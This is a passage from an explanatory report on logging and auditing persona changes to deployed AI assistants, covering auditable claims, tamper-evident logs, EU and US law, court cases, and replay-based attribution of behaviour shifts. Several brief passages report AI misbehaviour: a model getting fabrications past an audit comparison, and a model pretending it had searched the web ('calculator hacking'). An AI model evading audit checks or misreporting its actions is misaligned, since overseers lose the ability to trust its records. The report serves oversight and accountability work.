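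In an earlier set of records, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the exemptions that the researchers had named beforehand. Adding exemptions afterwards cut these false flags to one. A model that knew the rules got 35 fabrications past the comparison by reusing genuine sentences from the same record, and the researchers then had to tighten the rules. All the runs were short programming tasks in one laboratory.

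Dai and colleagues studied records of what agents did rather than who changed them, but a release tool that logs its own releases has the same weakness. For a deployed assistant, the second writer could be a gateway, a program run by the deployer that passes every request to the model. The gateway can hash each system prompt and record the model name and tool permissions, but it has no access to the provider's own filters. The provider may hold a third record. In their experiment, the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls exactly matched the separate program's copies.

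### Turning a promise into a claim that someone can check

"We log every change" is hard to test as it stands. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, October 2026) adapts a method from financial auditing to such statements. A claim is auditable if it specifies four things before anyone looks at the evidence. An integrator that says "the client approves every prompt change" could restate that claim as follows (the details are invented).

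| Element | Restated claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Change policy, version 3: the deployer must approve the exact hash of each system prompt before release |
| Actions and period | All system prompts used in live conversations in June |
| Records and their writers | Prompt hashes from the deployer's gateway; signed approvals from the deployer's approval system |
| Decision rule | Every hash in the gateway's record needs an earlier approval |

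The auditor can reach three verdicts. The claim is supported if the evidence covers every action in the period and all of them followed the policy. It is contradicted if the records establish a single violation. If the violation is a missing approval, the approval records must be complete for the relevant time, because otherwise the approval might have been given and its record lost. In every other case the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

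Supporting a claim is therefore much harder than contradicting it. Zhao's proof compares a history in which an agent took only approved actions with one in which it also took an unapproved action and left it out of its log. The log is identical in both, so an auditor who has only that log can never find the claim supported, even if the log is signed. The same argument applies to an integrator that keeps the only record of its own releases.

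Zhao illustrates the method with a constructed case in which a firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's chat interface logged a confirmation under a user's account. The firm's policy, however, required a grant, which is a permission that a separate authorisation server issues for a particular recipient and attachment. The server's log was complete and contained no grant for that email, so the email contradicted the firm's claim. For persona changes, a note in an integrator's release tool that "the client agreed" is also only a confirmation, whereas a signed approval from the deployer's own system that includes the prompt's hash is a grant that others can verify. A grant does not show what the approver understood, and an agent that could use the approver's account could obtain one.

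Another part of the case shows the difference between integrity (whether anyone has altered the entries) and completeness (whether all the entries are there). The agent's signed log passed verification and listed three emails, but the mail gateway had delivered four from the same account. A person might have sent the fourth, so it was impossible to tell whether the agent had sent it.

Nobody has tested the method on real records. Its proofs also assume that the audited company may omit actions but never invents them. Dai and colleagues made a harness invent text, and a company could just as easily log a test it never ran. Favourable entries therefore need a second record too, such as the stored replies from the test.

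### Checking that no entry is missing

Configuration identifiers provide a direct test of completeness. Every identifier that appears in a conversation must lead back to log entries that explain it:

1. List every identifier in the period's conversation records, with the times when it first and last appeared.
2. Look up the component versions behind each identifier.
3. Find the entry that introduced each version, and check that it took effect no later than the version's first appearance.
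4. Work in the other direction and check that each entry for a live change matches at least one conversation.

Suppose June's conversations contain 14 different identifiers and the log has entries for 13. The fourteenth appears in 60 conversations between 02:10 and 02:40 one night, and its prompt hash matches no entry. Someone used an unlogged prompt for about half an hour. The log-keeper should record this as a finding and can identify the affected conversations. If a log entry matches no conversation, the change may never have reached a user, or some conversation records may be missing.

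The test is much weaker if the integrator's software produces both the log and the identifiers, because someone who bypasses the release tool might leave the old identifier in place. The deployer's gateway should therefore compute the identifier from each request. The deployer can roughly check that all the traffic went through the gateway by comparing the gateway's records with the provider's bill, which normally counts requests or the amount of text. These checks don't detect an unannounced update to a model whose name stays the same, so the daily probes are still necessary.

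### Confidential values, names and old entries

An integrator may not want other clients to see its prompts, and a bank may not want to publish the score at which its assistant involves staff. Either can log a hash of the secret and disclose the secret itself only if a dispute requires it.

A plain hash does not hide a short value. An escalation threshold between 0.00 and 1.00, given to two decimal places, has only 101 possible values, so anyone who sees the hash can hash all 101 and find the match. A 3,000-word prompt is too long to guess from scratch, but someone who has last month's version could test likely changes to a single number in it against the new hash.

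The company can prevent this by combining the value with a salt, a long random number, before hashing it. A 128-bit salt gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities for each threshold, far too many to try. To open the entry later, the company discloses the value and the salt, and others recompute the hash. Each entry needs a new salt, because opening one entry would disclose a shared salt and make the others guessable. The hashes in a Merkle proof need salts as well, because a proof for one client can include the hash of another client's entry.

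A company that loses the salt, or claims to have lost it, can no longer prove what it logged. The contract should therefore treat a hash that nobody can match to its original entry as a missing record. The company could also deposit a sealed copy of each salt with an outside body.

The shared log can also leave out staff names. Each person gets a code, such as "integrator, prompt engineer 3", and the employer keeps the list that connects codes to names. One code for a whole role would be too vague, because nobody could check that the author and the approver were different people. A code also doesn't identify anyone if it stands for a key that many programs share. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a figure of 45.6 percent for the share of organisations that run AI agents on shared keys.

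Role codes also make it easier to delete personal data. When the employer no longer needs a name, it can delete the name from its private list without changing the hashed entry. The company can likewise delete the text of old prompts and keep the hashes in the log. Crosby and Wallach's tree also lets an operator delete old events under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted no others.

Companies should keep change entries available for as long as someone can bring a complaint about the period they cover. They may want to delete conversations much sooner to protect users' privacy. Before doing so, they should run the completeness test and keep the list of identifiers with their dates and counts, which contains nothing the users wrote. Answering a user's complaint will still require that user's own identifier, so a company that deletes it with the conversation may be unable to say which configuration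 the user had.

### Who should keep the log

The companies can share one log, link separate ones, or give the task to a neutral custodian.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One shared log | All changes appear in one sequence | One company usually runs it, and the others must reveal their changes to it |
| Linked separate logs | Each company controls its own secrets | An investigator has to collect and join several logs |
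| Neutral custodian | Evidence survives even if the companies collude | Extra cost, and another organisation to trust |

Ojewale and colleagues designed their audit trail as a shared ledger, which is the easiest arrangement to search. They leave open how developers, auditors and regulators would use it in practice. A shared ledger suits a deployer and an integrator that work closely together, but a provider with thousands of customers is unlikely to write to a separate log for each of them.

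A shared log also needs software that can handle several writers at once. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests in which programs writing to one log at the same time lost 9.66 percent of the records with two writers and 31.32 percent with eight, with no warning from the software. A hash chain would not reveal records lost before they joined the chain. A database that processes one write at a time should prevent these losses, and each writer should wait for the database to acknowledge the record before releasing a change.

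With linked logs, each company keeps its own record and cites entries in the others' logs by their hashes. The integrator's entry for a new prompt can contain the hash of the provider's entry for the model that the prompt was written for, and the deployer's approval can contain the hash of the integrator's entry. If the provider rewrites its entry, the hash that the integrator cited will no longer match. The links also help establish the order of events when the companies' clocks differ, because an entry that contains another's hash must have come later. The IETF draft allows for this, since an entry in its logs can be the hash of a signed record from another party.

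*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out a standard that a custodian could use. It was written for software supply chains but works for statements of any kind. A company signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks that the statement meets its registration rules, adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt, which others can verify without contacting the service. Several companies can file statements under one identifier, such as a code for the assistant, and encrypt them so that the service cannot read them.

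The custodian confirms that a company made a statement but doesn't verify that the statement is true. The custodian could also show different logs to different people, so it needs witnesses, as any other log operator does. Microsoft offers a service of this kind for signed software, but it also hosts models for other companies. If an assistant ran on one of those models, Microsoft would be part of the deployment chain and therefore not a neutral party.

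Linked logs are the best default, because they need the least agreement between companies and expose the fewest secrets. Where users or regulators may need to rely on the log, each company should also send its checkpoints to a custodian outside the chain. This adds little work, since a checkpoint is only a few lines long however large the log becomes. Checkpoints don't contain the log entries themselves, so for an assistant that gives medical or debt advice, the custodian should also keep encrypted copies of the entries, with a way to open them if the company that wrote them closes down.

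## What law and contracts require to be recorded and disclosed

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general law requiring a persona change log. Some rules require parts of such a log, and others penalise a company that withholds its records. The companies involved have to settle the rest by contract.

### Event logs and change records under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses that count as high-risk, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A typical customer-service chatbot is in neither group. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* gives chatbots as an example of a lighter tier, where operators must tell users that they are dealing with AI. That duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and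 a company could change its assistant's persona repeatedly without breaching it.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postpones the start of the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products (EUR-Lex). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension, because the dates don't depend on when technical standards are ready.

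A high-risk system in use before the date that applies to it comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly after that date, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company that relies on this exemption will need to show that it has made no significant design change, and a dated change log is the obvious evidence.

For high-risk systems, the Act requires two records that are easy to confuse.

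| | Event log | Record of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Articles 11 and 18, Annex IV |
| Content | Events that the system records automatically as it runs | Versions, planned changes, relevant changes over the system's life, and dated and signed test reports |
| Who keeps it | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | Provider |
| Minimum period | Six months | Ten years after the system goes on the market |

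The European Commission's *Article 12* gives three purposes for event logs: to identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on the market, and let deployers monitor it in use. Zhao notes that the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual log contents, such as inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions, do not satisfy the article where people and AI work together. This interpretation, which is not a ruling, is based on the researchers' view that many serious failures come from unclear roles and failed delegation.

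The Annex IV record is closer to a persona change log, but it covers only "relevant" changes the provider makes, and the annex doesn't define "relevant". It also doesn't require the provider to name who approved each change. Authorities can demand to see the record, but these articles don't give users that right.

Because the retention periods differ, if a user complains a year after a conversation, the provider must still have its record of changes but may have deleted the event log that shows which version the user had.

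### When a change makes a deployer the provider

The Act uses "provider" for systems as well as models. Under the definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company is the provider of a system if it develops the system, or has someone develop it, and puts it into service under its own name. The bank in the constructed example may therefore be the legal provider of its assistant as well as the deployer, even though an integrator built the assistant and another company trained the model.

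The bank can still be a deployer if it leaves the engineering to others. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) reports that the Commission's November 2026 transparency guidelines tie that status to responsibility for deciding to use a system and for how it is used, and do not require technical control.

The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways in which a deployer or another company can become the legal provider of a high-risk system that someone else supplied:

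- It puts its own name on the system, although a contract can allocate the duties differently.
- It makes a substantial modification, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the legal provider of that system, but it must supply technical documentation, details of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A deployer should check the original provider's terms for such a clause before relying on its help.

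A change is a substantial modification if it passes three tests:

1. It came after the system went on the market or into service.
2. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, the process of showing that the system meets the high-risk requirements.
3. It affects compliance with those requirements, or it alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

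The second test works much like a predetermined change control plan for a medical device. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, observes that it gives providers a strategic choice, since a provider that describes many future changes in its first assessment will have fewer to reassess later. Schnurr wrote the paper for a series supported by companies including Apple and Microsoft, though he alone is responsible for its contents.

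He gives several examples that the definition does not clearly settle. In one, a retailer's personnel department uses a setting provided by the vendor to lower the cut-off for shortlisting job applicants. This may change the risk even though nobody has touched the code or the training data. In another, the vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version, which significantly affects accuracy. Whether that is a substantial modification depends partly on what the first assessment anticipated. Changing the escalation threshold or the model snapshot in a high-risk assistant would raise the same questions.

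Schnurr also describes a hospital where one system rates patients' surgical risk and another uses the rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. When the first system's vendor recalibrates it under an approved plan, the second system may perform worse, although nobody has changed it and neither system has undergone a substantial modification. The second system's vendor would find nothing in its own records to explain the decline.

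The bank's edit of 5 March 2026 would probably fall outside all these rules. Annex III covers the assessment of creditworthiness but not general debt advice, so the assistant is probably not high-risk, however much the edit affects customers. If the bank started using the assistant to assess loan applicants, its purpose would change and it could become high-risk, even if nobody edited the prompt.

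The rules for models leave a similar gap. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that a company that modifies a general-purpose model does not always become the provider of the modified version. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Neither the guidelines nor the Act specifies who must ensure that smaller modifications comply. Fine-tuning a large model on a few thousand warmer replies would fall far below the threshold, and editing a system prompt involves no training. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that current duties apply mainly to the model, although many changes happen in the components around it.

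The Omnibus adds one power that could preserve a persona's history. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, now supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. It can order a company to keep all data and documents the Office considers necessary to assess compliance with the Act, and it has five years to act on a breach. But it can't use this power to settle a private dispute about tone, and the order can only preserve records the company has made.

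### Product liability for software and its updates

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) gives companies a stronger reason to keep change records, because a court can order companies to produce them. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, including software used over the internet. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence.

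Under the directive, individuals can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. They cannot claim for purely financial loss. A customer of the bank who paid extra interest because the assistant never mentioned an adviser would therefore have no claim under the directive, although a customer who developed a medically recognised illness might.

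A recital also excludes information from the definition of a product. A company could argue that its assistant only gave bad information, and a claimant could reply that the software that wrote the answer was defective. Courts will have to decide when a bad answer counts as a defect in the software.

Under older product liability rules, a manufacturer could generally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. The new directive removes that defence if the defect results from something within the manufacturer's control, such as:

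- an update or upgrade
- the lack of an update needed for safety
- a substantial modification

The manufacturer's control includes changes that others make with its authorisation or consent. The bank could count as a manufacturer, because the definition includes a company that has someone else design a product. If an approved prompt edit made the assistant unsafe, the bank could not defend itself by showing that the assistant was safe at launch. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then makes it available, also becomes a manufacturer.

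Once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present complex evidence in a form people can understand. If the defendant fails to disclose, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to rebut this.

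For a persona change, the relevant evidence would include the old and new prompts, the test results and the approval. A well-kept log would make the order easy to obey. Without one, the company might have to piece together the history from code repositories and old messages, and a gap in the records could look like concealment.

### American disclosure rules

In the United States, the rules that come closest to covering persona changes apply to particular customers or products. The laws on frontier AI (the most powerful models) mainly concern catastrophic risks.

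| Rule | What a company must disclose | Does it reach a persona change? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal procurement guidance of December 2025 | Documentation about a language model sold to a federal agency, which can include system prompts and third-party modifications | Yes, but only for federal purchases |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53), in force since January 2026 | A report on each new or substantially modified frontier model, and any material change to the developer's safety framework | Rarely |
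| New York's RAISE Act, effective January 2027 | Similar safety frameworks, and reports of safety incidents | Rarely |
| California's companion chatbot law (SB 243), in force since January 2026 | The operator's protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide | Yes, for that protocol |

The federal guidance, a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, implements an executive order of July 2025 against what the order calls "woke AI". The order allows a vendor to show its model's ideological judgments by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or evaluations. The order is about political bias, but the system prompt also determines how often an assistant refuses requests or refers people elsewhere. An agency that obtains the prompt when it signs the contract still needs to require the vendor to report later edits, or its copy will go out of date.

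California's SB 53 contains the requirement most like a change log. A large developer that materially modifies its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under such a rule, the unannounced revisions Zhu found in developers' frameworks would matter legally if they were material. But the law concerns risks such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so a prompt edit that made a debt-advice assistant less forthcoming would fall far outside it.

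SB 243 requires an operator to publish details of its suicide protocol and, from July 2027, to report each year how many crisis referrals it made. The law excludes bots used only for customer service, so it would not cover the bank's assistant. As with OpenAI's police referrals, the annual total will be hard to interpret without a dated record of the threshold for making a referral.

### Raine v. OpenAI

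*Raine v. OpenAI* shows why the history of a behaviour policy can matter in court. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. In October they amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had twice deliberately weakened its rules on self-harm.

According to the complaint, OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. The parents allege that in May 2024, shortly before the release of GPT-4o, OpenAI told the model to continue such conversations and give users space to feel heard. They also allege that in February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to take care in risky situations. They say OpenAI made these changes to keep people using the product.

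OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer of November 2025. It attributed the harm at least partly to misuse of ChatGPT, including breaches of OpenAI's terms, which barred minors from using it without a parent's consent. It also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that the complaint quoted his conversations selectively. At the end of 2025, no court had decided whether the allegations were true, and anyone relying on the case should check the docket for later rulings.

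The parties could agree on the date and wording of every policy and still disagree about what ChatGPT was trained or instructed to do. To settle that, they would need the history of the models and prompts used in Adam's conversations, which published policies cannot provide. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine providers they assessed ties its content policy to a particular model version.

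Dates can still rule out some changes as causes. OpenAI began to release its notoriously flattering GPT-4o update on 24 April 2025, almost two weeks after Adam's death, so that update can't have contributed, though earlier versions could have. Nobody could establish from a change log alone that either alleged revision caused his death, because that also depends on the conversations and on everything else in his life.

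### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A deployer can be liable to a user for an assistant's error, no matter who in the deployment chain caused it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt used the airline's website chatbot after his grandmother died. The chatbot said passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but according to a page it linked to, the airline did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt applied after flying, and the airline refused him a refund.

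Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for what its chatbot had said. The tribunal took this as a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's replies, and had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

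Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. The tribunal noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, but did not need to know who had written the answer or built the software. A change log would therefore probably not have spared the airline from having to pay. If an outside supplier had introduced the error, a log could have helped Air Canada recover the money from that supplier.

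The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. It also concerned a false statement about a fare, and a customer who complains only that an assistant has become colder would struggle to identify a comparable false statement.

### Whether a log creates evidence against its keeper

A company's lawyers may object that a detailed log helps people who sue the company. In the constructed bank example, the integrator wrote in its log entry that nobody had tested offers of an adviser. If a customer sued, this would be an admission that the integrator had overlooked an obvious question. A vaguer entry would give the customer less to use.

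A vague log protects its keeper less than it appears to, because staff messages, saved versions of the prompt and the client's own emails can reveal the same facts without the explanation that a good entry gives. A log can also show that its keeper acted properly. If Cass had sent NEDA a dated notice that Tessa would start to compose its own answers, a copy would have supported Cass's account far better than a reference to its contract.

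Some legal rules also make it less risky to keep honest records. In US federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally prevents a claimant from using a later repair to prove negligence or a defect. Logging a repair made after an injury is therefore less risky than a company might expect, although state rules vary. Destroying records once a lawsuit is foreseeable is much riskier. If a company deliberately deprives its opponent of electronic evidence, a federal court can tell the jury to presume that the lost information was unfavourable to the company.

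In the EU, a court can presume that a product was defective if the company withholds a log. This does not fully answer the objection, because a company may never have kept a log to withhold. The directive partly closes that gap by requiring courts to presume a defect when the claimant shows that one is likely but faces excessive difficulty proving it because of technical complexity.

The objection still holds for a company that has made a harmful change and would prefer that nobody found out. Its users and clients would want to know, so they should not rely on the company to keep a log voluntarily. A company can reasonably limit entries to facts and predictions and keep its lawyers' advice in separate, confidential documents, but it should not omit a test result because it is embarrassing.

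### Contract clauses

Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the suppliers will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. The Omnibus allows fines for breaches of this duty. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms, but companies outside the high-risk rules can agree on their own terms now.

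The wording below is a proposal, and the periods are starting points for negotiation.

| Clause | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Notice period | The supplier gives 30 days' written notice of a planned change to any listed component, and notice within 24 hours of an urgent change. |
| Right to pin | The supplier keeps each snapshot available for at least six months after offering a successor, and does not redirect requests to another version without consent. |
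| Access to entries | Within five working days of a request about a complaint, the supplier provides all relevant log entries and the full text of the versions they cite. |
| Retention | Each party keeps change entries for ten years after the change ceases to have effect, and configuration identifiers for three years after the conversation. |
| Preservation | On written notice of a complaint, each party stops deleting related entries, versions, test results and conversations until the complaint is resolved. |

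If the notice clause covered only "material" changes instead of changes to listed components, the supplier would decide which changes to disclose. A sixty-day notice period would give the deployer more time to test, but might delay useful repairs.

A small deployer may be unable to get these terms from a large model provider, but it can use release notes and its own daily probes instead. The right to pin needs an exception for a snapshot with a serious security fault. When the exception applies, the supplier should explain the fault and help the deployer test the replacement.

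A company under investigation will object that access could expose trade secrets. The parties can agree that only named investigators may read the full text, or that an outside expert will read it and report to both sides. Either arrangement is better than a summary written by the company.

The retention periods follow the Product Liability Directive. A person normally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and the right to compensation usually expires ten years after the product went on the market. That right can last 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. Keeping identifiers for only three years is a compromise with privacy, because a link between a person and a conversation is personal data even after the text is deleted. The operator of a medical assistant may need to keep identifiers longer.

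The preservation clause must cover automatic deletion, or a scheduled job may erase a conversation after a complaint arrives. It should name the person at each company who can stop that job. A request to erase personal data does not necessarily override the clause, because EU data protection law lets a company keep data it needs for a legal claim. Preserving a hosted model is harder. If the provider will not keep the model snapshot available until the complaint is resolved, the contract should at least require the provider to give warning before retiring it, so that the parties can first run an agreed set of test conversations.

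## Using the log to find what caused a change in behaviour

If the companies in a deployment chain have preserved old prompts, snapshots and conversations, investigators can rerun earlier versions of the assistant to see which change altered its behaviour. They should do this before asking who was entitled to make the change, because an unauthorised change may have had no effect and most of the damage may have come from one that was properly approved.

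### The procedure

1. Restate the complaint as a rate.
2. Confirm that the rate moved by more than chance, and find out when.
3. List every change in force during the bad period that was not in force during the good one, including inferred changes.
4. Exclude changes that came too late or never reached the users concerned.
5. Replay stored conversations, which means running them again under different configurations, with each combination of the remaining changes.
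6. Apportion the total shift among those changes.
7. Examine separately who authorised each change and on what terms.

The first four steps need only the log and the conversation records. Replay also needs working copies of the old components, so it is the step most likely to fail.

A routine daily test can date a shift in behaviour to the day. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to chatbots every day for 30 days. The confidence and scores of Mistral's chatbot fell on 27 September 2026 and stayed at the new level for the rest of the month. For five of the eight quantities measured, every daily value after the change lay beyond every value before it. Mistral renamed its incognito mode the same day, and a separate "Think" option disappeared the next day. Mistral did not state which model ran behind the new interface,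 so the researchers did not know which component had caused the shift.

### The bank's complaint

In the hypothetical bank example, customers in hardship complain in March 2026 that the assistant no longer offers them a human adviser. All figures for the bank in this section are invented.

Staff define the rate as the share of hardship conversations in which the assistant offers an adviser in its first reply after the customer mentions hardship. The rate was 62 percent from 23 February to 1 March and 41 percent from 9 to 15 March. Both periods run from Monday to Sunday, and no logged change took effect during either, so each rate reflects a single configuration. Even with only 200 conversations a week, a 21-point fall would be far too large to attribute to chance.

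The log contains four candidates:

| Code | Change | In effect from | Made by |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | New model snapshot behind the alias that the assistant uses | 3 March | Provider |
| P | "resolve in chat where possible" added to the system prompt | 5 March | Integrator |
| T | Distress score for handover to an adviser raised from 0.6 to 0.8 | 6 March | Bank |
| R | New retrieval documents | 16 March | Bank |

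Staff need only a reliable timestamp to exclude R, because the rate had already fallen before the new documents went live. They can also exclude a change by its scope. If T had applied only to the mobile app and the rate had fallen equally in the web chat, T could not have caused the fall there.

The dates are not enough to separate the effects of the other three changes. Only M was live for the first two days, then M and P for about a day, then all three. The two short periods contain few conversations, and customers never used the new prompt with the old model, so the integrator has to create the missing combinations by replay.

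### Replaying the conversations

The integrator takes 400 stored conversations with customers in hardship and cuts each one off after the message that first mentions the hardship. The assistant then writes the next reply under each of the eight combinations of M, P and T. Everything else has to stay the same, including the retrieval documents, the decoding settings and the grader that counts the offers.

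| Changes applied | Replies offering an adviser (invented) | Fall from 62 percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0 |
| M | 60% | 2 |
| P | 50% | 12 |
| T | 56% | 6 |
| M and P | 46% | 16 |
| M and T | 54% | 8 |
| P and T | 43% | 19 |
| M, P and T | 41% | 21 |

Staff can use the first and last rows to check the replay itself. The replay gives the rate from before the complaint with no changes, and the rate from after it with all three. If the last row had been 48 percent, 7 points of the fall would have remained unexplained, either because someone had made a change that nobody logged or because the replay differed from the live service in some way. Staff should report such a gap as unexplained rather than spread it over the known changes, because the replay did not show that those changes caused it.

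Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI ran the same kind of check on a much larger scale in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They replayed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. Like the integrator, they kept each conversation up to a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. When the live rate of a misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay had correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time.

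Some of their forecasts were badly wrong. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking" (using the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web) in 1.7 of every 100,000 cases, but the live rate was 35.2. To find out why, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model was the same, so any difference from the live rate had to come from the replay environment. Such differences accounted for most of the error in the worst forecasts. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. An integrator that skips this check could mistake a fault in its test environment for an effect of the new model.

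Williams and colleagues also found that the typical misbehaviour varied more over the life of one model than between models. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. The bank should still look at several weeks before the complaint, in case the week at 62 percent was unusually good.

Replay is harder when the assistant uses tools. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes mock replay, in which the new configuration receives the tool results recorded at the time, from live replay, in which it queries the current systems. Mock replay is better for finding causes because, in a live replay, a customer who has since cleared her arrears would get a different answer for reasons unrelated to the prompt.

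However, under a new configuration the assistant may look up something it didn't look up under the old one, so no recorded result exists. *NovaFabric* stops a mocked replay with an error if it diverges from the recording, which is safe but leaves the conversation out of the results. If this happens more often under one configuration than another, the comparison becomes biased. In a test with programming agents, Williams and colleagues had another language model make up the missing results. At first, a model that tried to tell real sequences from simulated ones mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would produce, when the simulator could consult the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network services.

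These methods depend on what the companies stored. NovaFabric's lighter recording modes keep some tool results only as hashes, which are useless for replay. Companies may prefer hashes for privacy, but they lose part of their ability to replay.

### Dividing the fall among the changes

M alone lowered the rate by 2 points. The standard error of a difference between two samples of 400 conversations is about 3.4 points at these rates, so a drop this small could easily be due to chance.

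Replaying the same 400 conversations under each configuration makes the comparison more sensitive. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) used the exact McNemar test for replayed conversations of this kind. The test leaves out conversations with the same outcome both times and compares how many changed in each direction. Suppose M removed the offer from 20 conversations and added one to 12 others, a net loss of 8 in 400, or 2 percentage points. If M made no difference, each of those 32 changes would be equally likely to go in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five, so the result would still not be good evidence that M had any effect.

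The simplest way to divide the fall among the three changes is to start with all of them in place and remove each one on its own. Removing P raises the rate from 41 to 54 percent, removing T raises it to 46 and removing M raises it to 43. These effects of 13, 5 and 2 points add up to 20, one less than the 21-point fall. Adding each change on its own to the old configuration gives effects of 12, 6 and 2 points, which also add up to 20. The totals fall short because a change's effect can depend on which others are present.

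Shapley shares, a method from game theory named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, deal with this by considering every order in which the changes could have been made. For each order, one records how much further the rate fell when each change was added. A change's share is its average over all the orders. If *v* is the fall produced by a set of changes and there are *n* changes, the share of change *i* is

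*φᵢ* = (1/*n*!) Σ [*v*(*i* and the changes before it) − *v*(the changes before it)]

where the sum runs over all *n*! orders. Three changes have six orders:

| Order | M | P | T | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, P, T | 2 | 14 | 5 | 21 |
| M, T, P | 2 | 13 | 6 | 21 |
| P, M, T | 4 | 12 | 5 | 21 |
| P, T, M | 2 | 12 | 7 | 21 |
| T, M, P | 2 | 13 | 6 | 21 |
| T, P, M | 2 | 13 | 6 | 21 |
| Average | 2.3 | 12.8 | 5.8 | 21 |

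In the first row, for example, M lowers the rate from 62 to 60 percent, then P lowers it to 46 and T to 41. The changes were actually made in this order. The averages add up to exactly 21 before rounding.

If the eight samples are independent, each share has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so M's share can't be distinguished from zero. P's share is 7 points larger than T's, and the standard error of that difference is about 2.5 points, so P was probably the larger cause.

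Both methods are worth reporting because they serve different purposes. Removing one change at a time shows what a repair would achieve today. If the integrator withdraws P, the rate should return to 54 percent, and if the bank also restores the old threshold, it should reach 60. Shapley shares divide the fall that has already happened among the changes.

Three changes require 8 combinations and 3,200 replies. Ten would require 1,024 combinations and about 410,000 replies, so it helps to exclude as many changes as possible beforehand. If many candidates remain, investigators can average over a random sample of orders instead of all of them.

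### When changes interact

In the bank example, the three methods give similar answers because the changes hardly interact, but in other cases they can disagree completely. Suppose an assistant can find its advisers' telephone number in two places, the system prompt and a leaflet. The integrator deletes the number from the prompt, and the assistant's behaviour does not change. A week later the bank deletes the leaflet, and the rate at which the assistant offers an adviser falls by 20 points.

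| Method | Integrator's deletion | Bank's deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse one change at a time | 20 | 20 |
| Add one change at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Order in which they happened | 0 | 20 |
| Shapley | 10 | 10 |

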